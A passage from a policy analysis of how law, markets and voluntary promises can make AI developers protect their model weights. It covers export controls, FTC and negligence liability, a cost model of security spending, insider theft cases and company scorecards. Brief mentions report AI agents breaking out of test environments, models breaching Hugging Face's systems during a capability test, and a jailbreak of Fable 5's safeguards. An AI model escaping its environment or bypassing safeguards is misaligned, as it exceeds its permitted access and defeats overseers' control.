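This gives the consortium little hold over a company that can resign. If Larkfield learned in March that it would fail its audit in May, it could leave in April and announce that it would follow its own policy from then on. The public register would show only that its certificate had ended, and nobody outside the consortium would learn about the forty people who can read a spare copy of its weights. Mitch and colleagues doubt that a consortium would have enough power to prevent this. In their reading, even the industry-led schemes for electricity and payment cards depend on government-authorised powers, and an AI consortium would start with none. Its members would also have to be willing to expose one another.

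The agreement could make leaving harder by requiring a year's notice, during which audits continue and the consortium publishes the results. Members could also pay a deposit of, say, $50 million, which they forfeit if they leave with a serious fault uncorrected. Courts generally enforce terms like these between businesses, although they may strike down a forfeit that looks like a punishment and bears no relation to the loss. But strict exit terms could deter developers from joining, so a consortium that wants every leading developer as a member has a reason to keep both the terms and the standard mild. Mitch and colleagues predict relatively lenient requirements.

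Customers could do more than the consortium can to hold a developer to the standard. If Larkfield's largest clients had contracts that let them cancel when it lost its certificate, resigning would cost it revenue. Clients could already require a developer to warrant a named security level, with or without FASSO. A client could sue for breach, but members of the public generally couldn't, because they aren't parties to the contract. This approach also depends on clients caring about weight theft, which may not affect their own data.

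A joint boycott of uncertified developers would be more powerful but legally dangerous. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had refused to approve its burner and that gas companies then refused to supply fuel for it. The Supreme Court let the antitrust case proceed. Cloud companies that agreed to shut out an uncertified developer might face a similar suit, particularly if the developer's rivals had written the standard.

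One advantage of industry certification over a purchasing rule is that the people writing the standard would know which controls work in a research laboratory. This matters because, as Mitch and colleagues point out, a control can be difficult and expensive without making theft much harder. Developers may also follow rules more faithfully if they helped to write them. These are good reasons to expect a useful standard up to about SL3, but they are less persuasive at SL4 and SL5, where developers would be voting on whether to slow down their own research.

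### Export licences

Export law lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. A wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also take away a company's right to export. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) calls the first export controls on model weights.

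The AI Diffusion rule applied to weights from models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), it exempted openly released weights and those of any closed model less powerful than the best open one. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that other weights needed a licence for export to any country. BIS would normally refuse the licence if the recipient or its parent company was headquartered outside the United States and 18 partner countries.

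Companies from those countries could avoid the licence requirement if they met certain conditions, including a security standard. The recipient had to certify its compliance in advance and keep the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's security guidelines for data centres. Suppose Larkfield, an American company, wanted to run its model in its own data centre in Poland, which was not among the 18 partners. It could send the weights without a licence if the facility met the guidelines. To give the weights to a Polish company instead, it would need a licence and probably wouldn't get one. BIS (2025) gave companies until 15 January 2026 to meet the storage conditions.

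If the rule had taken effect, it would have made a set of guidelines legally binding, but only for some copies of the weights. The storage conditions applied to exports, so a developer that kept every copy in the United States could ignore them. Export law can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, but the rule exempted permanent employees of American and partner-country companies, so it offered little protection against insiders. A developer could also avoid the rule entirely by publishing its weights.

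The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. BIS argued that the rule's requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and strained relations with dozens of countries. It told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The guidance it issued at the same time concerned chips and did not restore the conditions for storing weights. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists a policy statement on chips used to train AI models, advice on preventing their diversion, and guidance on China's own advanced chips.

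The old rule remained in the regulations, at least for a time. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* said that BIS had not yet published a formal repeal, and the security guidelines still appeared in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations last checked in August 2026. Companies therefore had a written standard for protecting exported weights, but officials had promised not to enforce it.

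Thirteen months after the withdrawal, Commerce used its export powers on two specific models. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order for voluntary reviews, it told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

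The dispute was mainly about misuse of the models through Anthropic's service. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the government's concern as a "jailbreak", a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. That report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

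Still, few measures discussed so far have made a developer act so quickly. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day, although it thought the government was wrong. If Commerce sent a similar letter about weight files and licensed only developers that met SL3, developers would have a strong reason to meet it. Even a developer that kept its weights in the country might need a licence to let foreign employees work with them. To avoid the SL3 condition, it would have to keep those employees away from its best models.

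The legal basis for the June letter is uncertain. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel both to treat a model itself as controlled technology and to treat access over the internet as an export. BIS concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that its supporters think BIS lacks that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

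A letter about weights would be easier to defend, because the regulations already cover the transfer of a file, as Hoefer notes. But he also objects to making policy by letter, because each private decision becomes a precedent that nobody outside the government has had a chance to comment on. Other developers also learn little from these decisions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the 26 June exemption by finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). A company hoping for the same treatment would need to know which safeguards he meant. Mondaq suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that concern it under a temporary category of controlled items. BIS could publish security conditions for weights in the same way, so that companies could plan for them.

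### Deceptive claims, negligence and insurance

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act even against a developer that has signed no contract and exported nothing, because Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC normally presumes that an express claim matters. It used this power against Zoom in 2020, alleging that the company had promised users end-to-end encryption while holding keys that could unlock their meetings. Zoom settled and agreed to run a security programme and submit to regular outside assessments.

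Zoom paid no fine because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first deceptive claim. The order creates the binding duty. Such orders typically last 20 years, and a company that violates one can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing failure counted as a separate violation.

A published standard would help the FTC write an enforceable security order. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court refused to enforce an order that required a medical laboratory to have "reasonable" security, because the order did not tell the company what to do. An order against an AI developer could avoid that problem by listing controls from RAND's SL3 benchmark. The FTC can also act against unfairly weak security when a company has made no promise about it, but it must then show substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid. It is unclear whether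 that would cover a stranger injured by someone else's use of a stolen model.

Negligence law gives an injured person their own claim against a company if they can show that it owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused their injury. A voluntary standard can be evidence of what reasonable care requires, but it doesn't settle the question. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a working radio would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. By the same reasoning, a developer could meet a weak industry standard and still be negligent.

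American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. If a control costs $5 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a theft by two percentage points, and the theft would do $1 billion of damage, the control prevents $20 million of expected damage a year, so omitting it looks unreasonable. The calculation counts harm to everyone, so it could make a developer consider losses that strangers would otherwise bear. However, nobody has reliable figures for the theft of weights, and a company would have to be able to pay for the damage, which Larkfield could not do if it came to $50 billion.

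Theft creates other obstacles, because a court might decide that the developer owed no duty to strangers injured by a criminal, or that only the criminal was responsible. Many American courts also refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. A company sued for missing a benchmark could cite RAND's statement that its benchmarks are not a complete standard. States could give voluntary standards more influence by rewarding companies that adopt them. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over stolen personal data if they follow a recognised security framework, but the law does not cover model weights.

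An insurer can ask about particular security controls before selling a policy, charge more for weak answers and refuse to pay if the answers were false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had misstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the two sides soon agreed to treat the policy as void. An AI developer's insurance policy could likewise require SL3. But insurers have almost no record of weight thefts on which to base prices, and cyber policies often exclude the value of stolen trade secrets. Since 2023, Lloyd's has also required insurers in its market to exclude certain very damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. A rich developer that dislikes the terms can go without insurance unless a lender, customer or law requires it.

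### A false claim of SL3 protection

Suppose that in February 2027 Larkfield announces on its website that it protects the weights of its best model at SL3. In fact, forty researchers can read a spare copy, and any of them could take it without a colleague's approval. Nobody has stolen anything, but the head of security has told the executives twice that the company does not meet SL3.

Larkfield's lawyers would first argue that the statement was not false. RAND defines SL3 by the attackers a system could probably stop, so they could present the claim as an honest opinion about Larkfield's chances of stopping them. The defence is weak here, because RAND's benchmark calls for limiting access to a few people and requiring approval from more than one person, and the executives' own expert had told them that the company fell short. It would be stronger if Larkfield had missed only one minor control.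 A contract or certificate can prevent this argument by listing the controls that count as SL3.

| Route | What else must be true | What Larkfield could lose | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC action | The claim is likely to mislead customers about something that matters to them | Control over its security programme, under a long order | Established law |
| False Claims Act | It knowingly billed an agency under a contract where SL3 affected payment | Three times the government's loss, plus penalties | Established law |
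| SecureAI | It needs authorisation to sell to agencies | Federal business | Proposal |
| FASSO | It is a member | Its certificate | Proposal |
| Export licence | It made the same claim to Commerce to get a licence | The licence, fines and possible prosecution | Established ban on false statements; no enforced security rule for weights |
| Negligence | Someone suffers harm that better security would have prevented | Compensation to the victim | Established law, uncertain for stolen weights |
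| Insurance | It gave the insurer the same assurance | Its cover | Established contract law |

The FTC could challenge the website statement most directly, because it could act even if Larkfield had no government contract and nobody had stolen its weights. Larkfield would argue that the statement wasn't material because customers don't care who can copy its weights as long as their own data is safe. The usual presumption that express claims are material helps the FTC, and a company that advertises a security level presumably expects it to influence customers. State prosecutors could use their own consumer laws, and also SB 53 if the statement misrepresented how Larkfield was following its published framework.

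Investors might also have a case if they bought shares because of the claim. In 2024 a federal judge let the Securities and Exchange Commission pursue a fraud claim over a security statement on the website of SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had compromised. The commission dropped the case in 2025, before any final judgment on the statement.

The False Claims Act would matter only if Larkfield had a suitable federal contract. If an agency paid $40 million for a model under a contract that required SL3, and a court found that it would have paid $10 million less for one with weaker protection, Larkfield would owe $30 million, three times the difference, plus penalties. A security engineer who brought the case would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million of that. This gives her a considerable reason to come forward, and without someone like her the government might never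 learn about the spare copy.

Now suppose that thieves take the weights and use them in an attack on a hospital that injures a patient. The patient could use the website statement as evidence that Larkfield regarded SL3 as appropriate and achievable, but would still have to show that SL3 would probably have prevented the theft. If the thieves were a criminal gang, RAND's definition of SL3 would help the patient show this. If they were one of the most capable foreign intelligence services, Larkfield could reply that they would have succeeded against SL3 too, and the patient might lose even though Larkfield's statement was false.

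Larkfield could have avoided most of this by writing that it was "working towards" SL3, a claim that would have been hard to disprove. Only a buyer, insurer or licensing office that required SL3 itself, and checked, could then have made Larkfield remove the spare copy.

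## Whether a company's own interest is enough to protect its weights

If keeping the spare copy put enough of Larkfield's own money at risk, the company would delete it without a buyer, insurer or licensing office forcing it to. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a standard way to estimate how much such a company should spend on security, by weighing the cost of protection against the loss it prevents. In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to external costs, the harm that a breach does to people other than the company.

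### How much a company would choose to spend

In the model, a company spends an amount z on extra security, and each further dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The starting vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack would succeed if the company spent nothing extra. L is what the company itself would lose in a breach, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. A leading AI developer can assume it will be attacked, so here L is the company's own loss from a breach.

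Gordon and Loeb consider two families of formulas for how spending lowers the risk. The simplest formula in one family gives the breach probability as

S(z) = v / (1 + az)

where a measures how much protection a dollar buys. The company's total cost is the expected loss that remains plus the money it spends on security:

vL / (1 + az) + z

This total is lowest where one more dollar of security saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives vaL / (1 + az)² = 1, so the company's best spending is

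z = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

If vaL is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing extra.

As an invented example, suppose that a theft of its weights would cost Larkfield $2 billion, or half a year's revenue. Suppose also that v is 0.5 and a is 0.1 per $1 million, so the first $10 million of spending halves the risk. With the loss L in millions of dollars, vaL is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2,000 = 100, and its square root is 10. Larkfield therefore does best by spending (10 − 1) / 0.1, or $90 million, which leaves a 5 per cent chance of theft.

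If the thieves would also do $18 billion of harm to other people, for example by attacking hospitals, society's loss is $20 billion. By the same formula, the best amount to spend is then about $306 million, which leaves a risk of about 1.6 per cent. The figures below are rounded.

| | Larkfield spends $90 million | Larkfield spends $306 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of theft | 5% | 1.6% |
| Larkfield's expected loss | $100 million | $32 million |
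| Larkfield's total cost, including security | $190 million | $338 million |
| Expected harm to others | $900 million | $285 million |
| Total cost to society | $1,090 million | $622 million |

Larkfield stops at $90 million because the next dollar would save it less than a dollar. That dollar would save other people about nine dollars, but they don't decide what Larkfield spends. If the board spent $306 million, the company would be about $148 million worse off on average, and other people would be spared about $615 million. A board might do this out of conscience, but it would have to explain to investors why it hadn't kept that money for chips, as a rival had.

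Nobody knows the real values of v, a or L for model weights. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple way to determine the probabilities, and that very large losses are hard to estimate too. But under this formula the gap between the company's choice and society's doesn't depend on v or a. As long as the company spends anything at all, the risk it accepts exceeds the best risk for society by a factor of

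√(total harm / the company's own loss)

In the example this is √10, or about 3.2. The useful estimate is therefore how much of the harm from a theft would fall on the developer rather than on everyone else.

The 2015 extension also found that counting external costs raises the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected external loss. For Larkfield that limit is about $3.3 billion, far more than the extra $216 million the formula recommends, so the limit is little help in setting a budget. Mitch and colleagues cite the extension when they explain why companies in competitive markets put off spending on security.

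### Where the model fits weights badly

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, and a theft of weights could involve either. The model assumes that a company cares only about average costs. A company facing ruin would spend more on security than the model suggests, to avoid the risk. This partly supports relying on companies' own interest, but a company can't lose more than it is worth, and the harm to outsiders could exceed that amount.

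Other simplifications work against them. The model assumes that a company can add security a dollar at a time, but SL4 and SL5 require it to rebuild whole systems. Suppose that isolating its weights would cost Larkfield $400 million and cut the risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The company would not do it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $80 million, even though the expected loss to society would fall by $800 million.

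The model also covers only a single moment, so it leaves out the advantage of being first to market. For a developer racing a rival, months of delay may be the largest cost of better security. Much of what the company loses by being late goes to the rival, so the company loses more from the delay than society does. Including the delay would widen the gap.

Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas describes information that becomes extremely expensive to protect when it is very vulnerable. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only if the starting vulnerability is between about 10 and 70 per cent. Above that, a company does best to spend nothing. A developer that expects no defence to stop a top foreign intelligence service might reasonably spend nothing on that threat and concentrate on criminals. The range widens as the potential loss grows, so if a theft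 would harm society more than the company, society may still want protection against an attacker the company has chosen to ignore.

Anthropic and xAI both left some or all state attackers out of their security promises, as this reasoning would predict. But a company that was just being honest about what it could achieve would have made the same exclusions.

Companies may also spend more on security than is best for society, because thieves can choose the easiest target. Part of what a company gains from better security therefore comes from diverting thieves to competitors. The model leaves this out because it treats the threat as fixed.

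### What thieves and leakers have taken

The known cases give a rough test of these ideas. They don't include the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, because those were failures to control a model and nobody stole its weights.

| Case | Were weights taken? | Who bore the cost? | What did the company change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama, 2023 | Yes | Meta lost little; no serious harm to others is on record | Sought removal of copies, then released the next version openly |
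| Mistral, 2024 | Yes, a compressed copy of an older model | Mistral lost little | Announced nothing |
| Intrusion at OpenAI, 2023 | No, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI, mostly in embarrassment a year later | Announced nothing at the time |
| Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–23 | No sign of it; he took chip and data-centre secrets | Google, though the amount is disputed | Announced nothing |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | No public evidence of it | Unclear | Added guardrails, but over misuse |
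| Distillation campaigns | No | Developers, and perhaps the public | Better detection and stricter account checks |

In both cases where weights certainly got out, someone outside the company with legitimate access leaked them. Meta gave the first Llama models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a file-sharing network. A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer put it online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and publicly suggested that the uploader credit the company.

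That relaxed response makes sense if the companies lost little. Neither depended on keeping those models secret, and Meta let anyone download Llama's successor that July. The leaks show how easily a company can lose control of a copy it has given to someone else, but they are little evidence of how well a developer would guard a model that earned it billions. They also don't prove that Meta or Mistral spent too little on security, because both models were well behind the best of their time and the leaks apparently did little harm to outsiders either.

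Google had much more to lose, so it had a strong reason to protect its secrets. Ding, a software engineer, took information about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

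Ding nevertheless moved files to a personal account for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates the uploads from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. Prosecutors said he took more than 500 confidential files, Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported. They also said he had an intern scan his badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he promoted his own company in China. That company wrote in one document that it had experience with Google's computing platform and only needed to replicate and upgrade it.

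A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described a theft for China's benefit, but in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would help the Chinese government. The trade-secret counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The United States has since sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, Hess (2026) reported in October in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

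Google's loss is hard to measure. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In a later filing, summarised in MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that the sentencing range was therefore zero to six months. The judge went above that range because he thought it understated the seriousness of the theft. Even so, a sentence of under a year is a weak deterrent for an engineer who hopes to found a company on what he takes.

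The case shows that a strong private interest doesn't guarantee good protection against insiders. But one theft doesn't prove that Google spent too little. Even at the level of spending that is best for society, Larkfield in the worked example would still face a 1.6 per cent risk. A compulsory rule would have helped only if it had required a control that detected or stopped what Ding was doing, such as a limit on how much confidential text one employee could copy.

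The intrusion at OpenAI reveals more about incentives. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. He did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They believed the hacker was a private individual, and he had taken no information about customers or partners.

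The company may have been right that the theft endangered nobody. But by staying silent, it also avoided part of the loss that should have pushed it to improve its security, since customers and investors couldn't react to a breach they hadn't heard about. Defenders of company policies often cite the fear of a damaged reputation, but that fear works as an incentive only if people find out about breaches.

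### Copying through the front door

The reports of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos don't establish that anyone copied its weights. Officials reportedly feared that the intruders would distil the model, which someone who already had the weights would not need to do.

Developers have described much larger distillation campaigns. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, two senior Trump officials described distillation as "stealing". Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* pointed out that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work. It also argued that the main danger, which the economic complaint misses,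 is that the copied abilities could reach criminals and other groups, because Chinese developers tend to publish their weights.

Both kinds of harm are plausible, and companies have clearly acted because of the private kind. Anthropic said it had built systems to detect distillation and made it harder to open fraudulent accounts. OpenAI went further, according to a July 2025 Financial Times report, and tightened its internal security faster after DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI believed had copied its own. It reportedly cut the number of employees who could see new work, kept some technology on computers without an internet connection, and installed fingerprint scanners.

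Those measures would not stop distillation, but they would make weights harder to steal. This is the best evidence in the record that competition can lead a developer to spend money on security. However, the company acted only in response to a visible rival, and it had kept quiet about an intrusion into its own systems two years earlier.

### Whether the private loss is already large enough

Defenders of company policies could reply that a developer would lose far more than $2 billion if its weights were stolen, because it might also lose its lead, its customers and the government's trust.

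We can test this reply with the formula. Suppose that the theft would cost Larkfield $20 billion and do the same $18 billion of harm to others. The company would then choose to spend $306 million, leaving a 1.6 per cent risk of theft. The best amount for society would be about $426 million, leaving a risk of 1.1 per cent. A gap would remain, but a regulator trying to close it might easily waste more than it saved.

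This reply succeeds only if the private loss is large compared with the external harm. If the theft of a model cost Larkfield $20 billion and did $180 billion of damage elsewhere, the company would again accept about 3.2 times the best risk. The abilities that make a model valuable, such as finding flaws in software, can also make a stolen copy harmful, so the private loss and the external harm may well rise together.

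How much of the harm falls on the company also depends on who steals the weights. A competitor wants the company's customers, so the company bears most of the harm. A criminal gang that uses the model for attacks may never take a customer from the company. A foreign intelligence service might keep the model for its own use, which would do little harm to the company but a great deal to the company's country. A company's own interest is therefore likely to protect weights better against competitors than against thieves who don't want to compete with it.

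Customers are a weaker source of pressure, because a theft of weights may not expose their own data. Some might leave if a rival used the stolen model to offer the same service at a lower price, but that pressure comes from competition.

Government trust is worth a lot of money, as Anthropic learned from the licence order of June 2026. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reported that Anthropic added guardrails to the two models concerned, and that OpenAI released its latest models widely only after weeks of discussion with officials.

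Any developer that watched this would want to stay on good terms with the government. But the officials were worried about what people could do with the models, so a developer could satisfy them with better guardrails without protecting its weights any better. The pressure also came from the state's power to stop a company from selling its product, so it is poor evidence that compulsion is unnecessary.

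### Thefts that nobody notices

The public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is encouraging, but the record would look much the same if a few thefts had gone unnoticed or companies had kept them quiet. If thieves had succeeded five times and each theft had a one in five chance of becoming public, there would still be a 33 per cent chance that none had.

Google's experience suggests that a company may not notice when an insider copies its files. According to the indictment, Google discovered Ding's year of uploads only after learning that he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing. It then searched its old logs, nearly eight months after the last upload. A more discreet engineer might have escaped notice altogether, and a spy service would have even less reason to reveal what it had.

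A company also has less financial reason to guard against a thief who keeps the theft secret. Suppose a foreign service stole Larkfield's model and used it in secret, costing the company only $10 million but doing $18 billion of harm to others. Then vaL is 0.5, and the company's best extra spending against that thief is zero. The controls it buys against criminals and competitors would also stop some spies. But Larkfield would have no financial reason to pay for measures that only help catch a thief it would otherwise never notice, such as a team that searches years of old logs for signs of copying.

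## Whether AI companies have kept their security promises

Larkfield would have another reason to search its old logs if it had publicly promised to and felt bound by that promise. Real developers have made promises about weight security since 2023. Outsiders have tried to check these promises by reading what the companies publish and comparing each version of a policy with the previous one.

### Sixteen companies and three questions about weights

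Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored every company that signed the 2023 White House commitments. Seven developers signed first, eight more companies followed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments cover eight subjects, including watermarks and unreleased weights, but do not specify what counts as keeping them. The researchers therefore turned 30 excerpts into yes-or-no questions. Three concern weights: whether the company keeps them in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and gives access only to people whose jobs require it.

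A company earned a point if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the question described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on about 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest until everyone agreed.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. Weight security did worst of the eight subjects. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent for it, with 11 companies at zero, while the detailed tables give 23 per cent and ten zeros. The figures differ because of how the researchers scored Palantir, a data-analysis company that they do not consider a frontier developer. They list it among the zeros in the text but give it full marks by default in the tables. Without Palantir the average is about 18 per cent, so the finding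 does not depend on how the company is scored.

| Company | Secure environment | Insider-threat programme | Limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | No | No | No |

The low average partly reflects who signed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a promise about weights made little sense for companies that hardly develop models. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, so it had little to protect after their release. But the seven developers that signed first earned only 8 of their 21 possible points, or 38 per cent, and they include most of the companies whose weights a thief would want.

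The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the study as evidence that companies kept their promises unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking and worst on weight security. The gap is real but somewhat exaggerated, because companies that make no images or audio automatically got full marks for watermarking. The average watermarking score was 92 per cent overall, but 84 per cent among the eight companies that do make them.

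### What a company's silence can show

A "No" in the table means the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how. Salesforce sells insider-threat detection, but it scored zero because nothing it published showed that it used such a programme for its own AI. Amazon missed the same point because the researchers found no evidence specific to its Nova models, though either company might have had excellent defences.

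A "Yes" does not prove good security either. Anthropic earned its point for an insider-threat programme because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. This written policy counted as evidence that the company had kept an earlier promise, though nobody tested whether the programme would catch a disloyal employee.

Silence is still weak evidence of poor security, because a company with good security has more good practices to report. Suppose that half of all developers protect their weights well, and that 40 per cent of those publish enough to earn a point, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A developer that publishes nothing then has a 40 per cent chance of being well protected, down from 50 per cent. That justifies some suspicion, but it does not come close to showing that the developer broke its word.

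Companies can reasonably withhold details of their security, and Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness could weaken the defences it describes, but secrecy is a poor excuse for disclosing nothing. For each of the three questions, at least one company gave a satisfactory answer without helping thieves, and a developer can confirm that it has an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme works. The study's firmest result is that, seventeen months after the first companies signed, the public could not confirm most of what they had promised about weights, and the White House had set up no way to find out.

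### Later scorecards

In July 2025, AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven developers on how well they were preparing for extreme security. Google DeepMind received 5 per cent, Anthropic 3 per cent, and OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek 0 per cent. The scores measure preparation for a very demanding standard, so they do not show that a company has failed at ordinary security.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve published policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that also rates developers. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, OpenAI was just behind, and the median was 18 per cent. Security scores vary widely depending on which part of a promise the criterion covers.

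| What the policy should contain | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| A target for how secure the weights should be | G42 90%; Google DeepMind and Meta 75% | OpenAI 10% |
| The measures the company will take | Amazon 74%; Microsoft 49%; Anthropic and OpenAI 40% | Meta 10%; Naver and xAI 0% |
| Proof that the measures reach the target | Amazon 50%; Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 25% | Eight companies at 10% or less |
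| Outside verification of that proof | Anthropic and OpenAI 25% | No substantive process at the other ten |

Meta set a clear security target but barely explained how it would reach it. OpenAI explained its measures but set no clear target, at least for models at its High level. Amazon did best on measures because it gave nearly three pages of specifics, including the encryption standards it uses. G42's high score deserves some caution because SaferAI had helped the Emirati company write its policy.

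Scores are lower towards the bottom of the table, where the criteria cover outside checks. Anthropic planned independent audits but had not made them mandatory, and OpenAI required them at the High level but described none for the Critical level above it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they gave credit for having a process whether or not it was a good one, and that a company with strong security and a thin policy would score badly.

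Scores are also low partly because the companies are being measured against aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that adopted its peers' best provision for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could promise much more without devising new provisions.

In the newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral had published no framework and received a D- or an F. The previous edition, in December 2025, also gave few grades above a C (Fortune, 2025).

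The institute is not neutral, since one of its indicators gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute says it left out what companies spend on protecting their weights because they rarely disclose it. The grades reflect how much companies have written down and how convincing experts find it. Three years after the White House promises, the public could not learn from any scorecard whether a developer's weights were hard to steal.

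### Promises that lapsed or changed

Promises to publish something are easier to check. Stelling and colleagues found that six of the companies that signed at Seoul had not yet published their safety frameworks: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none in the July 2026 index. xAI promised in its published framework to share evaluation results, but released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them.

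xAI also shows how a promise can vanish before it binds. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen, but anyone relying on the draft would have expected stronger safeguards at the moment when the thresholds disappeared.

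Anthropic had to meet its security promise in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its policy's weapons threshold. It released the model under ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May, eight days after a new version of the policy widened the exclusion for insiders. Under that version, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

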